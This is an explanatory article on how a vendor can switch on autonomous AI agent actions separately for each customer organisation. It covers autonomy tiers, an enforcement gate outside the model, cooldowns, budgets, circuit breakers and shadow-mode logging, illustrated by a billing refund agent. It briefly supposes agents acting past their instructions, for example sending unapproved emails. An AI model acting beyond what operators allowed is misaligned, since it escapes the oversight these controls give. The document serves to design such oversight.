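# Enabling autonomous AI actions one organisation at a time: shadow runs, preconditions, cooldowns and budgets

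## What is being switched on, and for whom

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a goal, then reasons over the text in front of it, selects a tool and its arguments, and reads the result, repeating these steps until it judges that it has met the goal. In a business, the tools are mostly systems the company already runs, such as an order database, a payment service or a help desk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool invocation" for any request from the model that causes an outside system to read, write, send or otherwise act on information.

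Among the deployed agents surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. Autonomy removes this intervention for some actions, so the agent issues a refund or restarts a service and a person learns of it afterwards, if at all. A vendor that runs one agent for many businesses has to decide separately for each business which actions the agent can take on its own.

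### One agent, 400 organisations

A vendor might run a billing-support agent for 400 organisations. An organisation, which engineers call a tenant, is one customer or business unit whose data, settings and agent actions the vendor keeps separate from those of the others. It can be part of a company. ConfigCat's *How to target features by tenants* gives the example of a bank whose regional office in Tyrol wants a feature that the rest of the bank does not have. The vendor can also be an internal platform team that serves the departments of its own company. Each organisation has an operator, the person or team who decides what the agent may do there and answers for it.

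One of the 400 is a retailer. The agent reads complaints from the retailer's customers about double charges and missing parcels, and proposes about 60 refunds a day of at most $100 each. It can also tag tickets, send replies and close accounts. "Refunds up to $100" is an action class, a group of actions under one rule. For each class, the operator picks an autonomy tier: the agent may observe, propose, act after approval, or act alone. The retailer might let the agent tag tickets alone, since a wrong tag takes a few seconds to fix, but only propose closing accounts. Promotion moves a class to a higher tier for one organisation, and demotion moves it to a lower tier. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out a similar ladder from assisted agents to governed autonomy, but its stages apply to an agent as a whole, not to its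 separate actions.

A class of actions usually starts in shadow mode. The agent decides on real cases, and the software logs the intended refunds without paying them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out a 90-day plan for a smaller company's first agent, calls this the plan's most important discipline, partly because it shows where data is missing and which errors employees had been correcting unnoticed.

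Each of the 400 organisations needs its own switch, mostly for reasons outside the agent, although a single switch would be simpler to build. The organisations have different rules. One seller accepts returns for 14 days and another for 60, so a refund on day 30 is wrong for the first and required for the second. Their data also differ. The retailer's payment records may update within seconds, while another organisation loads its charges overnight, so the agent there has no record of a refund that a clerk issued this morning. Finally, they tolerate different amounts of error. The retailer may find that one mistaken refund in a hundred costs less than the staff time saved, while a public body that has to account for every payment may not accept that error rate.

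In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance gives the example of a refund agent that overlooks the business's own extended returns period, a rule that a vendor cannot set once for all its customers. A UK vendor that switched on refunds everywhere at once would be making a decision for which 400 other businesses are responsible. The guidance covers only UK consumer law; elsewhere, the division of liability depends on local law and the contract.

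At the retailer, the agent can propose refunds of at most 60 × $100 = $6,000 a day. If all 400 organisations had the same volume, one faulty change behind a global switch could lead to up to $2.4 million in refunds in a day. If the fault were in a single organisation's data, the vendor would have to either tolerate it or stop the agent for the other 399 as well. *Governing AI Agent Actions in Production*, from FeatBit, which sells feature-management software, lists the single global switch among the common failures because it is useful during an incident but too coarse for normal operation.

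Separate settings for four action classes in 400 organisations add up to 1,600, and no one will review that many by hand. The vendor therefore needs sensible defaults, which operators then change where the defaults don't suit them.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer of the retailer writes that she paid twice for the same order. The agent finds two charges of $64 and proposes to refund one. The proposal goes through the gate before it can reach the payment service. The gate is code outside the model that executes a proposed action, holds it for a person, or rejects it.

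*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains why writing rules into the agent's instructions is not enough. An instruction never to send emails without approval makes an unapproved email less likely, but nothing blocks the email if the model proposes it anyway. The paper also separates voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy check itself and may skip it, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check. Podala Narasimha enforces compliance by keeping credentials on the servers that run the tools, away from the agent, and giving the agent no network route around those servers. In the billing example, the gate holds the key to the retailer's payment account, and the model can only submit a structured request with the action (refund), the order number and the amount ($64).

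Published sketches of such gates are incomplete. FeatBit's sample code checks whether the agent is enabled for this context, whether someone has disabled the tool, which mode applies and whether a person must approve. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) includes checks on the user's role, data rules and budget. Neither sketch includes a cooldown or reads the result back after the action. The order below combines the two and adds the missing steps. It is not an established standard, and contracts may divide control differently.

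| Step | Check on the $64 refund | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop switch | Has anyone halted refunds, for this retailer or for all 400 organisations? | The operator for the retailer, the vendor for everyone |
| 2. Autonomy tier | May the agent act alone here on refunds up to $100? | The operator chooses; the vendor sets the highest tier on offer |
| 3. Access permission | Does this retailer's credential allow a refund on this account? | The operator grants it; the payment service enforces it |
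| 4. Preconditions | Does the payment service show two settled charges and no earlier refund, and do the retailer's terms allow this one? | The operator states the business rules; the vendor writes the code that reads the facts |
| 5. Cooldown | Has enough time passed since the last refund to this customer? | The operator sets the wait, above a minimum from the vendor |
| 6. Budget reservation | Does $64 fit into what remains of today's budget? If so, set it aside. | The operator sets the retailer's cap; the vendor may cap all organisations together |
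| 7. Execution | Send the refund. | The vendor's code sends it; the payment service moves the money |
| 8. Verification | Does the payment service now show one refund of $64 on that charge? | The vendor's code checks it against the retailer's payment records |
| 9. Log entry | Record the proposal, the facts, the rules in force and the outcome. | The vendor writes it; the operator can read it |

The stop switch comes first so that it works whatever is wrong in the later steps. Access permission is a separate step from the tier because the tier expresses how far the operator trusts the agent with refunds, while the permission sets what the credential can reach. If a mix-up in the vendor's software attached another organisation's customer to the request, the request would pass the tier check but fail the permission check. Surapani and colleagues make a related distinction between authentication,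 which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether that request may go ahead. An agent with a valid credential can still lack the authority for the refund it proposes.

A precondition is a fact that the gate must verify immediately before an action, or the action does not run. Checking this late keeps evidence age low, which is the time between observing a fact at its source and acting on it. The agent may have read the charges several minutes ago, at the start of the conversation, so the gate reads them again. The next two steps use the gate's own records and take very little time, so the facts are still fresh when the action runs. But approval by a person can take hours. If a refund waits overnight for approval, a colleague may pay the customer in the meantime, so the refund should go back to step 1 once someone approves it.

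A cooldown is the minimum wait between one action and the next on the same target. An action budget caps the number, value or reach of autonomous actions in a period. The gate reserves money from the budget before it pays, so that refunds arriving together can't overspend it. Suppose $100 of the day's budget remains and two refunds of $64 arrive in the same second. If the gate checked each refund separately against the $100, it would approve both and spend $128. With a reservation, the first refund leaves $36 and the second has to wait for a person.

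An action refused at any step goes straight to the log entry, so the log shows what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. A circuit breaker runs alongside the nine steps and in effect operates the stop switch when nobody is watching. This rule halts autonomous actions automatically when a measured signal, such as the share of refunds that fail verification, crosses a limit.

### Where the practice comes from

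Hardly any of these parts began with AI. The separate switch for each organisation comes from the feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of software on or off without a new release. Flickr's *Flipping Out*, an early account, describes how the photo site's engineers put all their code on the live servers several times a day, including unfinished features. A flag kept each unfinished feature off in production and on in development, and a "flipper" could turn it on for single users. Google Cloud's *Use feature flags for multi-tenant architecture* applies the same technique to tenants, with rules that match a tenant's identifier or, in simpler cases, a separate rollout for each customer. A flag does not check whether a particular refund is right, however, and FeatBit advises using flags alongside access controls, not instead of them.

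Experience with software that acts unattended on live systems comes from data centres. *Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) describes how Microsoft automated the monitoring and repair of services that ran on tens or hundreds of thousands of computers. In 2011 Facebook introduced a service that took faulty servers out of production and requested their repair without human intervention. Facebook later estimated that the service, maintained by two engineers, did the work of about 200 system administrators. Facebook (2020) also describes a cap on how many servers may be under repair at one time, so that enough capacity remains. This is in effect an action budget. *Instance auto-repair*, part of the documentation for Ganeti, a tool for managing virtual machines, describes something close to autonomy tiers. It ranks four kinds of repair by risk, from fixing storage to reinstalling the machine, and administrators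 choose which level to allow for one machine, a group or a whole cluster.

Finance and web security contributed two further ideas. The market access rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block those above preset credit or capital limits. The checks stay under the broker's control even when a client's algorithm generates the orders, much as the gate stays outside the model. Content Security Policy, a browser standard that restricts what a page may load, lets a site publish a new rule in report-only form, so that the browser reports what the rule would have blocked but loads it anyway. The equivalent for agents is a policy dry run, in which the actions run and the system logs those the new rule would have blocked. Shadow mode doesn't run the actions, but the two are easy to confuse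 because both log what "would have" happened. A retailer that mistook a policy dry run for shadow mode could pay out 60 refunds a day without realising it.

### What language models add

An engineer can read a repair script and predict what it will do. Podala Narasimha points out that an agent's behaviour depends instead on a model, a prompt and everything the agent reads during a task. For a billing agent, that includes whatever the customer wrote in the ticket.

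An agent can produce different results from identical inputs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, with deliberate randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models. Success also depended on wording, much more for some models than for others, so a customer who writes "end my plan" may get a different result from one who writes "cancel my subscription". In the study's 26 airline customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious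 violations were rare.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 108 long professional tasks. They found that between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, changed band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs. We might expect less variation in refunds of at most $100, which are shorter and more uniform jobs, but the retailer can learn how much less only from its own cases.

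The other difficulty is that the agent changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that in April 2026 the company added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release. Changing the model has similar effects. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that different versions of one model family returned different output formats and made different errors on the same prompts. It also reports a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. It suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but chance could explain the failure equally well, given how much identical runs vary.

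Suppose an update made the billing agent wrong on three more decisions in every hundred. The retailer would see about two more wrong proposals a day among its 60, which a busy support team could easily miss. Across 400 organisations of the same size, there would be 720 more a day. Ordinary access rights do not protect against this because, as AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* observes, they assume that whoever holds them behaves consistently. The operator's evidence for switching on refunds comes from one version of the agent, at one organisation, for one action class. The log entry in step 9 should therefore record the model and prompt version along with the refund.

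## Sorting actions into tiers and setting them for each organisation

The operator sets the autonomy tier for an action such as a $64 refund in advance, and the gate looks it up when it checks the action. The four tiers differ in who carries out the action and when a person sees it. At "observe", the software only logs the agent's intended action. At "propose", a staff member reads the suggestion and carries it out in the retailer's own systems. At "act after approval", the software carries out the action as soon as someone approves it. At "act alone", the software carries out the action without approval, and people see it only afterwards.

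### Four properties of an action

An operator can sort actions by whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much a single action can lose, how many people it affects and how quickly someone would notice an error.

Reversibility is usually the most important criterion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that build and test software, ranks it above all others because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), an action's reversibility depends on the tool and how practical it is to roll the action back, regardless of who approved it.

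*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests a policy for each. The agent may act alone if the call changes nothing. If the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, it may act and then notify someone. If a further action can compensate at a known cost, the agent should ask or draw on a pre-approved budget. It should ask every time if recovery needs another person, and never act alone if the effect is irreversible. Unclassified tools count as irreversible.

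An undo command is not enough to put an action in a lenient class. Exact restoration requires a full copy of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without help, and it is impossible once an outsider has seen or acted on the change. Restoring an earlier state can also erase changes made since. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of small text files that a second person had edited in the meantime, the second person's work disappeared in all eight tests. At the retailer, restoring a customer record after a wrong edit could delete a delivery address that the customer had since entered.

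Reversibility alone isn't enough to set an action's tier, as refunds show. The retailer can recover a mistaken refund only by charging the customer again, which needs her cooperation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists moving funds as irreversible, and treats a transaction as partly reversible only if it is bounded in some way, for example by a cancellation window. On that basis the agent would never issue a refund on its own. But one action in this class can lose the retailer at most $100, which it can decide to write off. The retailer can rely on that limit only if the gate enforces it by checking the amount in the structured request. A free-text reply has no such limit, since the agent could promise a replacement sofa that the retailer then has to supply.

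The number of people affected matters separately from the loss. A wrong refund affects one customer, while an error in a shared reply template affects everyone who receives a reply based on it.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more errors accumulate. Suppose a fault makes five of the retailer's 60 daily refunds wrong, at $100 each. The loss is $500 if staff notice after a day, but $15,000 if nobody notices until the accounts team reconciles payments 30 days later. Customers complain about a missing refund much more often than about an extra one, so a 30-day delay is realistic. The gate's verification step would not catch these errors, because it only checks that the payment service carried out the gate's request.

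A workable way to combine the four properties is to take the lowest tier that any one of them calls for, and to raise it only where the gate can enforce a limit on that property. People can still disagree about how to classify an action. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. The differences came partly from assumptions, such as whether outsiders would observe a change. The review was not independent, so it doesn't establish which labels were right, but a vendor that classifies tools centrally should expect operators to disagree with some of its labels.

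### The retailer's tiers

The table applies the four properties to the retailer's billing agent. The entries are illustrative, and another organisation could reasonably choose differently. They show the tiers the retailer is aiming for, and most classes would start lower.

| Action class | Can the retailer undo it? | Largest loss per action | People affected | When a mistake shows | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
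| Look up a customer's orders and charges | Nothing changes | No direct loss if access is limited to this customer | One | When staff read the case | Act alone |
| Tag a ticket | Yes, in seconds | A short delay | One | When staff open the ticket | Act alone |
| Send a reply from an approved template | No, but a correction can follow | A little goodwill | One | When the customer answers | Act alone |
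| Send a free-text reply | No | Whatever the text promises | One | When the customer claims the promise | Act after approval |
| Refund one charge, up to $100, to the card that paid | Only with the customer's cooperation | $100 | One | Up to a month later | Act alone, once the evidence supports it |
| Close an account | Partly; reopening may not restore open orders | A lost customer | One household | When the customer next logs in | Propose |
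| Anything else | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Observe |

The refund row describes exactly what the class includes, because a definition like "all refunds except suspicious ones" would let through every case that nobody had thought of. Waghmare and Sufi also recommend describing exactly what is included when a rule relaxes a restriction. They give an example from databases, where a command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can call a function that does more.

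"Act after approval" also assumes that people review each proposal, and they may not. Hsu and colleagues would set the tier from the approval log. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the deployment belongs in a more autonomous tier, however it is configured. A clerk who clears 60 refunds in three minutes spends three seconds on each, and the retailer is then close to letting the agent act alone. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, they also suggest inserting an occasional wrong proposal, which the system intercepts before it can run.

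### Capability and permission

None of the properties in the table concerns how capable the agent is. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) rate each agent's technical capability from C1 to C5 and its permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. The capability rating sets the highest autonomy level the company may allow. Reviewers start at that level and move down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the application needs a redesign.

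Given the goal "find and fix data gaps", one of their deployed systems locates a gap in drilling sensor data, reads the logs to find the cause and starts a backfill job, which reloads the missing data. The system is at C4 because it can plan and complete a chain of steps like this, so it could technically run at A4, where nobody approves individual actions. The company runs it at A3, where a supervisor approves consequential actions and can intervene. An unsupervised backfill could corrupt the data pipelines that depend on it, degrade data without anyone noticing, or waste computing capacity. The company could also move the system down to A2, where it only recommends actions, and would not need to reassess its capability to do so.

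A second system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but runs at A2, because nobody can independently check its conclusions or correct badly sized equipment once it is down the well. Both cases come from the company's accounts of its own systems, and Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation of the framework to later work. The cases illustrate the reasoning, but they don't show whether the lower level prevented any damage.

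Separating capability from permission also helps a vendor with 400 organisations. The agent's capability is much the same at all of them and changes when the vendor updates the model, but each organisation's permission level should stay where its operator set it. If the vendor stored a single level for both, a better model would immediately widen what the agent may do at every organisation.

More autonomy isn't necessarily the goal either. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), which proposes a method for assessing AI deployments, argues that less independence can be the right outcome when it delivers the intended benefit at lower cost or exposure. For example, if the retailer's staff already read every complaint about a double charge, having them approve the refund too adds only a few seconds.

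### How the gate finds the setting

Besides the vendor's ceiling and the retailer's own tier, a project or task within the retailer may need a setting of its own. A simple rule is to take the lowest:

effective tier = min(vendor ceiling, organisation's setting, task setting)

A missing task setting imposes no limit, while a missing organisation setting falls back to the vendor's default, which should be low. If the gate cannot read a setting, it should treat the tier as "observe", because someone may have just lowered the setting.

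| Vendor ceiling | Retailer's setting | Task setting | Result for a $64 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Act after approval | None | Act after approval |
| Act alone | Act alone | Propose, during a sale | Propose |
| Propose, after the vendor finds a fault | Act alone | None | Propose |
| Act alone | None | None | Observe, the vendor's default |
| Act alone | Unreadable | None | Observe |

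Real products often resolve settings differently. ThoughtSpot's *Managing Org-aware features flags* describes a beta feature for switching AI functions on and off separately for each organisation on a shared installation of the company's data-analysis software. The software uses an organisation's override if there is one, and otherwise uses the current value for the whole installation. A change to the installation-wide value therefore takes effect immediately, but only in organisations without an override.

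This is convenient for choosing features but risky for autonomy. In the table's third row, if the vendor found a fault and lowered the general value, the retailer's agent would still issue refunds on its own. ThoughtSpot has no separate kill switch for overrides, so the installation's administrator has to withdraw the flag from each organisation. This permanently deletes the organisation's own value, although the audit log keeps a record of it. If the gate also applies a vendor ceiling to the override, the vendor can lower the ceiling to stop the agent acting on its own without deleting the retailer's setting, which takes effect again when the vendor raises the ceiling.

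GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the software-development platform, comes closer to the minimum rule. Administrators set each agent tool to allow, ask or deny for a group of projects, and a single project can only match or tighten the group's rule. If the software persistently fails to resolve the rules, the agent receives no tools. The documentation is inconsistent about what happens when nobody has set a rule. Its table of defaults gives "ask" for tools that write or delete, but the text below it gives "allow" for every tool. An operator would have to test which default applies.

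Inheritance can also hide who has which setting. GitLab's *Cascading Settings* explains that in an older design, a group without its own value inherited one from above, and the interface displayed inherited values like any others, so an administrator might not know which groups a change would affect. GitLab now recommends using a background job to copy each change down to every group and project. For autonomy, this would leave a delay between someone lowering a tier and the job reaching the last organisation, so the gate should read the vendor ceiling directly each time.

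A retailer may keep its refund tier for years, so it needs a setting with an owner and a history. The feature flag described earlier already switches software on for one tenant at a time, but GitLab tells its developers not to use feature flags for long-lived settings. It limits most types of flag to between two and six months, and requires a review every 12 months for operational flags, which have no fixed end. GitLab.com customers can't change flags themselves, and a setting can stay in the product as long as they need it. Old flags are also dangerous, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered in 2012 when it reused one.

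GitLab advises outside programs that read its flags to treat a missing flag as "enabled" once a rollout is complete, so that a finished feature doesn't vanish when developers delete the flag. A gate on autonomous actions needs the opposite default, because otherwise the agent would gain more freedom whenever a setting went missing.

### Who may change the setting

Some products let only the vendor decide how much to automate. In the small-business edition of Microsoft Defender, which protects computers against malware, customers cannot change the level of automation, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. This suits a small company without security staff, and the vendor has seen the same malware at many other customers. It would work badly for refunds, because each seller has its own returns policy and may be held responsible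 for mistakes.

In Defender for Endpoint, the edition for larger organisations, Microsoft lets customers choose a level for each group of devices. When the operator alone has control, it can apply local knowledge, but the vendor can hold back a faulty release only by withdrawing the product. ThoughtSpot splits control between two administrators. The customer's central administrator makes a flag available to an organisation, and that organisation's own administrator sets it.

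For the billing agent, shared control works best if either the vendor or the operator can lower a tier at once, but both must agree to raise it. To raise a tier, the vendor raises the ceiling and the operator raises the setting. This will make some organisations wait for a more autonomous tier that they could have used safely.

### Azure SRE Agent: several settings at once

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in services that run on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft lets it run any command in the Azure command-line tool. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two main modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as restarting a slow web service, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards.

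An action on Azure infrastructure depends on two separate conditions, the agent's run mode and its permissions. According to Microsoft, an agent in Autonomous mode that lacks permission for a resource prompts for temporary access on behalf of a user.

Review shows approve and deny buttons only for Azure infrastructure operations. The agent can still send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, unless the operator adds separate controls. The retailer's equivalent would be an approval rule that covered refunds but let free-text replies go straight to customers.

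The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but this setting is only a fallback. Response plans, which determine how the agent handles an incident, default to Autonomous, and so do scheduled tasks. An agent whose settings page shows "Review" may therefore still restart a production server without asking. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and advises watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching any trigger to Autonomous.

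These defaults have changed quickly. In 2025 Microsoft stated that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. In a March 2026 version of the documentation, response plans still defaulted to Review, and no plan or task could exceed the agent-wide mode. By June, response plans defaulted to Autonomous and the agent-wide mode was only a fallback. The version available in October 2026 restores a small part of the earlier limit. A standard user who creates a scheduled task through the programming interface cannot choose a mode above the agent-wide one, but this limit does not apply when the task is later changed or run. Operators therefore have to check the current settings rather than rely on an earlier reading of the manual.

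Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* also describes rules for individual tools. An administrator can set a tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny" across the whole agent. Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, which skips approval even in Review mode but cannot override an agent-wide "deny". An "ask" rule pauses the agent only in Review mode; in Autonomous mode the software approves the action automatically. Custom scripts called hooks take precedence over all these rules, so a hook that returns "allow" overrides even an agent-wide "deny". Narrower settings here can only loosen the rule above them, unlike those in GitLab's scheme, which can only tighten it.

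### Defender's change of default

Microsoft had to choose a default years earlier for Defender for Endpoint, which can remove or contain malicious files it finds. Customers choose among five levels: full automation, approval only for core folders such as the Windows directory, approval for everything outside temporary folders, approval for all folders, and no automated response. The three middle levels use a file's location as a rough measure of how much damage a wrong removal would do. An action still awaiting approval after seven days lapses, which has the same effect as a rejection.

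The default was originally approval for all folders. Organisations that joined from 16 August 2020 started with full automation. *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a Microsoft employee's post from January 2021, announced that existing customers who had opted into preview features would move to full automation on 16 February unless they had set levels for their own device groups. The reasons were better detection, a new option to undo removals, and cases in which malware stayed active while actions waited for approval. The post reported that organisations with full automation had 40% more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than those on lower levels.

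We can't conclude from this figure that full automation caused the difference. Many customers had chosen their own level, and those who chose full automation may have had more devices, more malware or better security teams. Suppose they encountered 140 samples per 1,000 devices, other customers encountered 100, and both groups removed everything. The first group would have 40% more removals with no benefit from automation. If instead both groups encountered 100 samples, and customers on lower levels removed only 71 because approvals lapsed, the figure would be about the same, but automation would have caused the difference. Microsoft gives neither the number of devices nor the number of infections, so we can't tell these cases apart. It also doesn't report how many harmless files each group lost.

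The change of default allowed a better test. Organisations that joined just before and just after 16 August 2020 started with different automation levels simply because of when they joined. Comparing how long malware stayed active on their devices, and how many removals they later reversed, would give a much closer estimate of automation's effect. The announcement doesn't include this comparison.

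### Should autonomy be the default?

Even without the 40% figure, there is a serious case for autonomy by default. Delay can itself cause harm, because malware can spread while an approval waits in a queue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues more generally that when a decision is due sooner than a competent person could review it, approving each action isn't possible, so the choice is between automating and not acting in time. Approval also takes staff time, and reviewers who accept everything add little protection. Microsoft says that more than 1,300 SRE agents in its own services save over 20,000 engineering hours a month, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product and doesn't count mistakes.

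The first argument against making full automation the default is that organisations tend to keep defaults. israelcohen describes organisations that remained at risk because they were "left with" the old setting. Organisations will keep a default of full automation just as readily, without anyone there having decided that the agent should act alone. Yet some products use this default. In Agenta's *Control what an agent can do*, a new agent's initial policy runs every tool without asking.

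Defender's actions are also unusually well suited to autonomy. They are narrow and usually reversible, and a file that is malicious at one company is generally malicious at others. Refunds are less suitable because they are hard to recover, whether they are correct depends on each seller's terms, and the customer can usually wait a day for her $64.

The retailer can estimate roughly how low the agent's error rate must be for acting alone to be cheaper than approval. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and takes two minutes over each refund, approval costs $1. If the agent acts alone, the retailer loses $64 on each wrong $64 refund. Assuming that the clerk catches every error and that waiting costs nothing, acting alone is cheaper when fewer than 1 in 64 refunds, or about 1.6%, are wrong. If each delay also costs the retailer 50 cents in goodwill, the break-even point rises to about 2.3%. Before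 the agent has handled any of the retailer's own cases, nobody knows whether its error rate is below the break-even point. A low default is therefore better for refunds until the retailer has measured that rate.

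## Building a shadow mode that records intended actions

Shadow mode lets the retailer estimate the agent's error rate before its decisions affect any money. The log should contain the refunds the retailer would have paid if the agent had acted alone, so the point where the software stops each action matters.

### Where to stop the action

The best place to record an intended action is between steps 6 and 7 of the gate, after the budget reservation and before the call to the payment service. By then the agent has decided and the gate has run every check, but no money has moved. Suppose the agent proposes 60 refunds in a day, and the gate would refuse nine because the apparent second charge was only a temporary hold on the card. Software that logged the model's proposals before the gate checked them would record 60 refunds, when the retailer would have paid 51.

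*Cordon* (2026), a design for grouping an agent's actions into transactions, distinguishes five stages at which a system can decide whether an effect becomes real, from before the agent plans to after the effect has happened. A system that decides early can prevent damage but has little evidence of what the agent does. Waiting provides more evidence, but an irreversible effect may happen first. Shadow mode needs to make this decision at the last point before anything leaves the vendor's software.

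Some checks can't run as they would live. The retailer's tier for refunds is still "observe", so the gate would normally stop every refund at step 2. In shadow mode, the gate should log the real tier and continue as though the tier were "act alone". The access check is harder because the safest credential for a shadow run is read-only. The gate can use the payment service's report of what the live credential allows, if one is available. Otherwise, the log should mark the permission as untested.

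The log should include refusals, as in live operation. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends a signed, timestamped record of the action, the policy evaluation and the outcome, whether the system allows or blocks the action. At the retailer, the nine refusals show how often the agent relies on the gate to catch its mistakes.

### Stub, copy or replay

The simplest design blocks the write and returns a stub, an invented result in place of the payment service's answer. Katta's *agent-shadow-mode* describes a small library that does this, written after an agent with a faulty loop sent 140 emails in 12 minutes. In shadow mode, the library logs each tool call's name and arguments and returns them to the agent, marked as a shadow call.

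The stub distorts whatever the agent does next. In live operation, the billing agent would receive a confirmation of the $64 refund, tell the customer and close the ticket. If it receives a shadow marker instead, it may treat the refund as failed and pass the case to a person. If the stub reports success and the agent checks the charges again, the payment service will still show two charges and no refund, so the agent may propose a second refund. Katta warns that decisions based on a tool's result will not match live behaviour. The log should therefore mark every action that follows a stub, so reviewers can give it less weight.

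Better stubs reduce the distortion. *Gecko* (2026) has a language model write each response, using the tool's specification and a running summary of what earlier calls would have changed. In a test on multi-step tasks, a model then judged whether the agent had succeeded. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures in both cases. The test measured the judge's accuracy, not how often the agent would have acted differently.

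Simulated tools also fail for simpler reasons. *MCP-Persona* (2026) points out that a simulated tool may lack a record, such as a user ID, that exists in the real system. In its tests, the baseline simulator also returned generic errors instead of the server's specific codes. An agent that would stop after reading "charge already refunded" might well retry after a generic error.

A second design lets the agent write to a copy of the system. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends this when previewing the agent's decisions isn't enough to test the writes themselves, for example to see whether simultaneous runs create duplicates. It calls this "shadow evaluation", although the actions do run, outside production. The copy can quickly become outdated. If the retailer copies its payment records at midnight and a clerk refunds a customer at 10:00, the agent may propose the same refund at 11:00. GitHub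 advises keeping the copy disposable and treating production records as authoritative.

The third design replays past cases, so a vendor can try a new prompt on last month's complaints within hours. But the agent has to see the records as they were at the time. If it reads today's payment records, it will find the refund the clerk later issued and propose nothing.

*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step where an agent went wrong, restores an earlier state by rerunning all the recorded actions and checking that every result matches byte for byte. This works because the same actions always produce the same results in its test environment. The retailer's records change all day, so to replay a case the vendor would have to store what the agent read. Even then, a new version of the agent might request a record that the old version never read.

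*ReplayRCA* also includes a control that vendors could copy. It tests the agent's original action in the same way as the replacement, because the agent may do better the second time by chance. Similarly, a vendor testing a new prompt should also replay the cases with the old prompt and compare the results.

Replay must also suppress writes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, lists duplicate side effects among the failures that occur when software replays actions after a restart. For the retailer, that would mean paying last month's refunds again.

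Stubs on current cases are the best starting point for the retailer, since they give evidence from its own customers and up-to-date records. The vendor can use a copy to test the refund call itself, and replay to compare versions before a release.

### What to record for one refund

The record has to contain enough for someone to judge the decision weeks later. The entries below are illustrative.

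| Field | Entry for the $64 refund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The retailer's identifier | Keeps its evidence separate from that of the other 399 |
| Target | Second charge on order 5531 | Reveals repeated proposals for the same refund |
| Arguments | Refund $64 to the card that paid; reason "double charge" | Shows the exact request that the payment service would have received |
| Evidence, with times | Two settled charges and no refund, read from the payment service at 14:32:06; returns terms version 12, read at the same time | Lets a reviewer use the facts available then |
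| Agent version | Model version and prompt version | Separates evidence from before and after an update |
| Settings version | Version 31, with its tier, cooldown and budget | Shows which rules applied |
| Result of each check | Stop switch off; tier treated as "act alone"; permission untested; preconditions, simulated cooldown and simulated budget passed | Shows which rule would have stopped a refund |
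| Gate's decision | Execute, at 14:32:07 | Gives the outcome the retailer would have had |
| Actual outcome | Suppressed; stub returned "success" | Confirms that no money moved |
| Earlier stubs in this case | None | Marks decisions based on invented results |
| What staff did | A clerk refunded $64 at 16:05 | Allows a comparison with the agent |

Ready-made logs may contain much less. Katta's library records the tool, its arguments, the time, whether the call was a shadow call, and any result or error. A reviewer could not tell from these fields which facts the agent used or which version of the agent was running.

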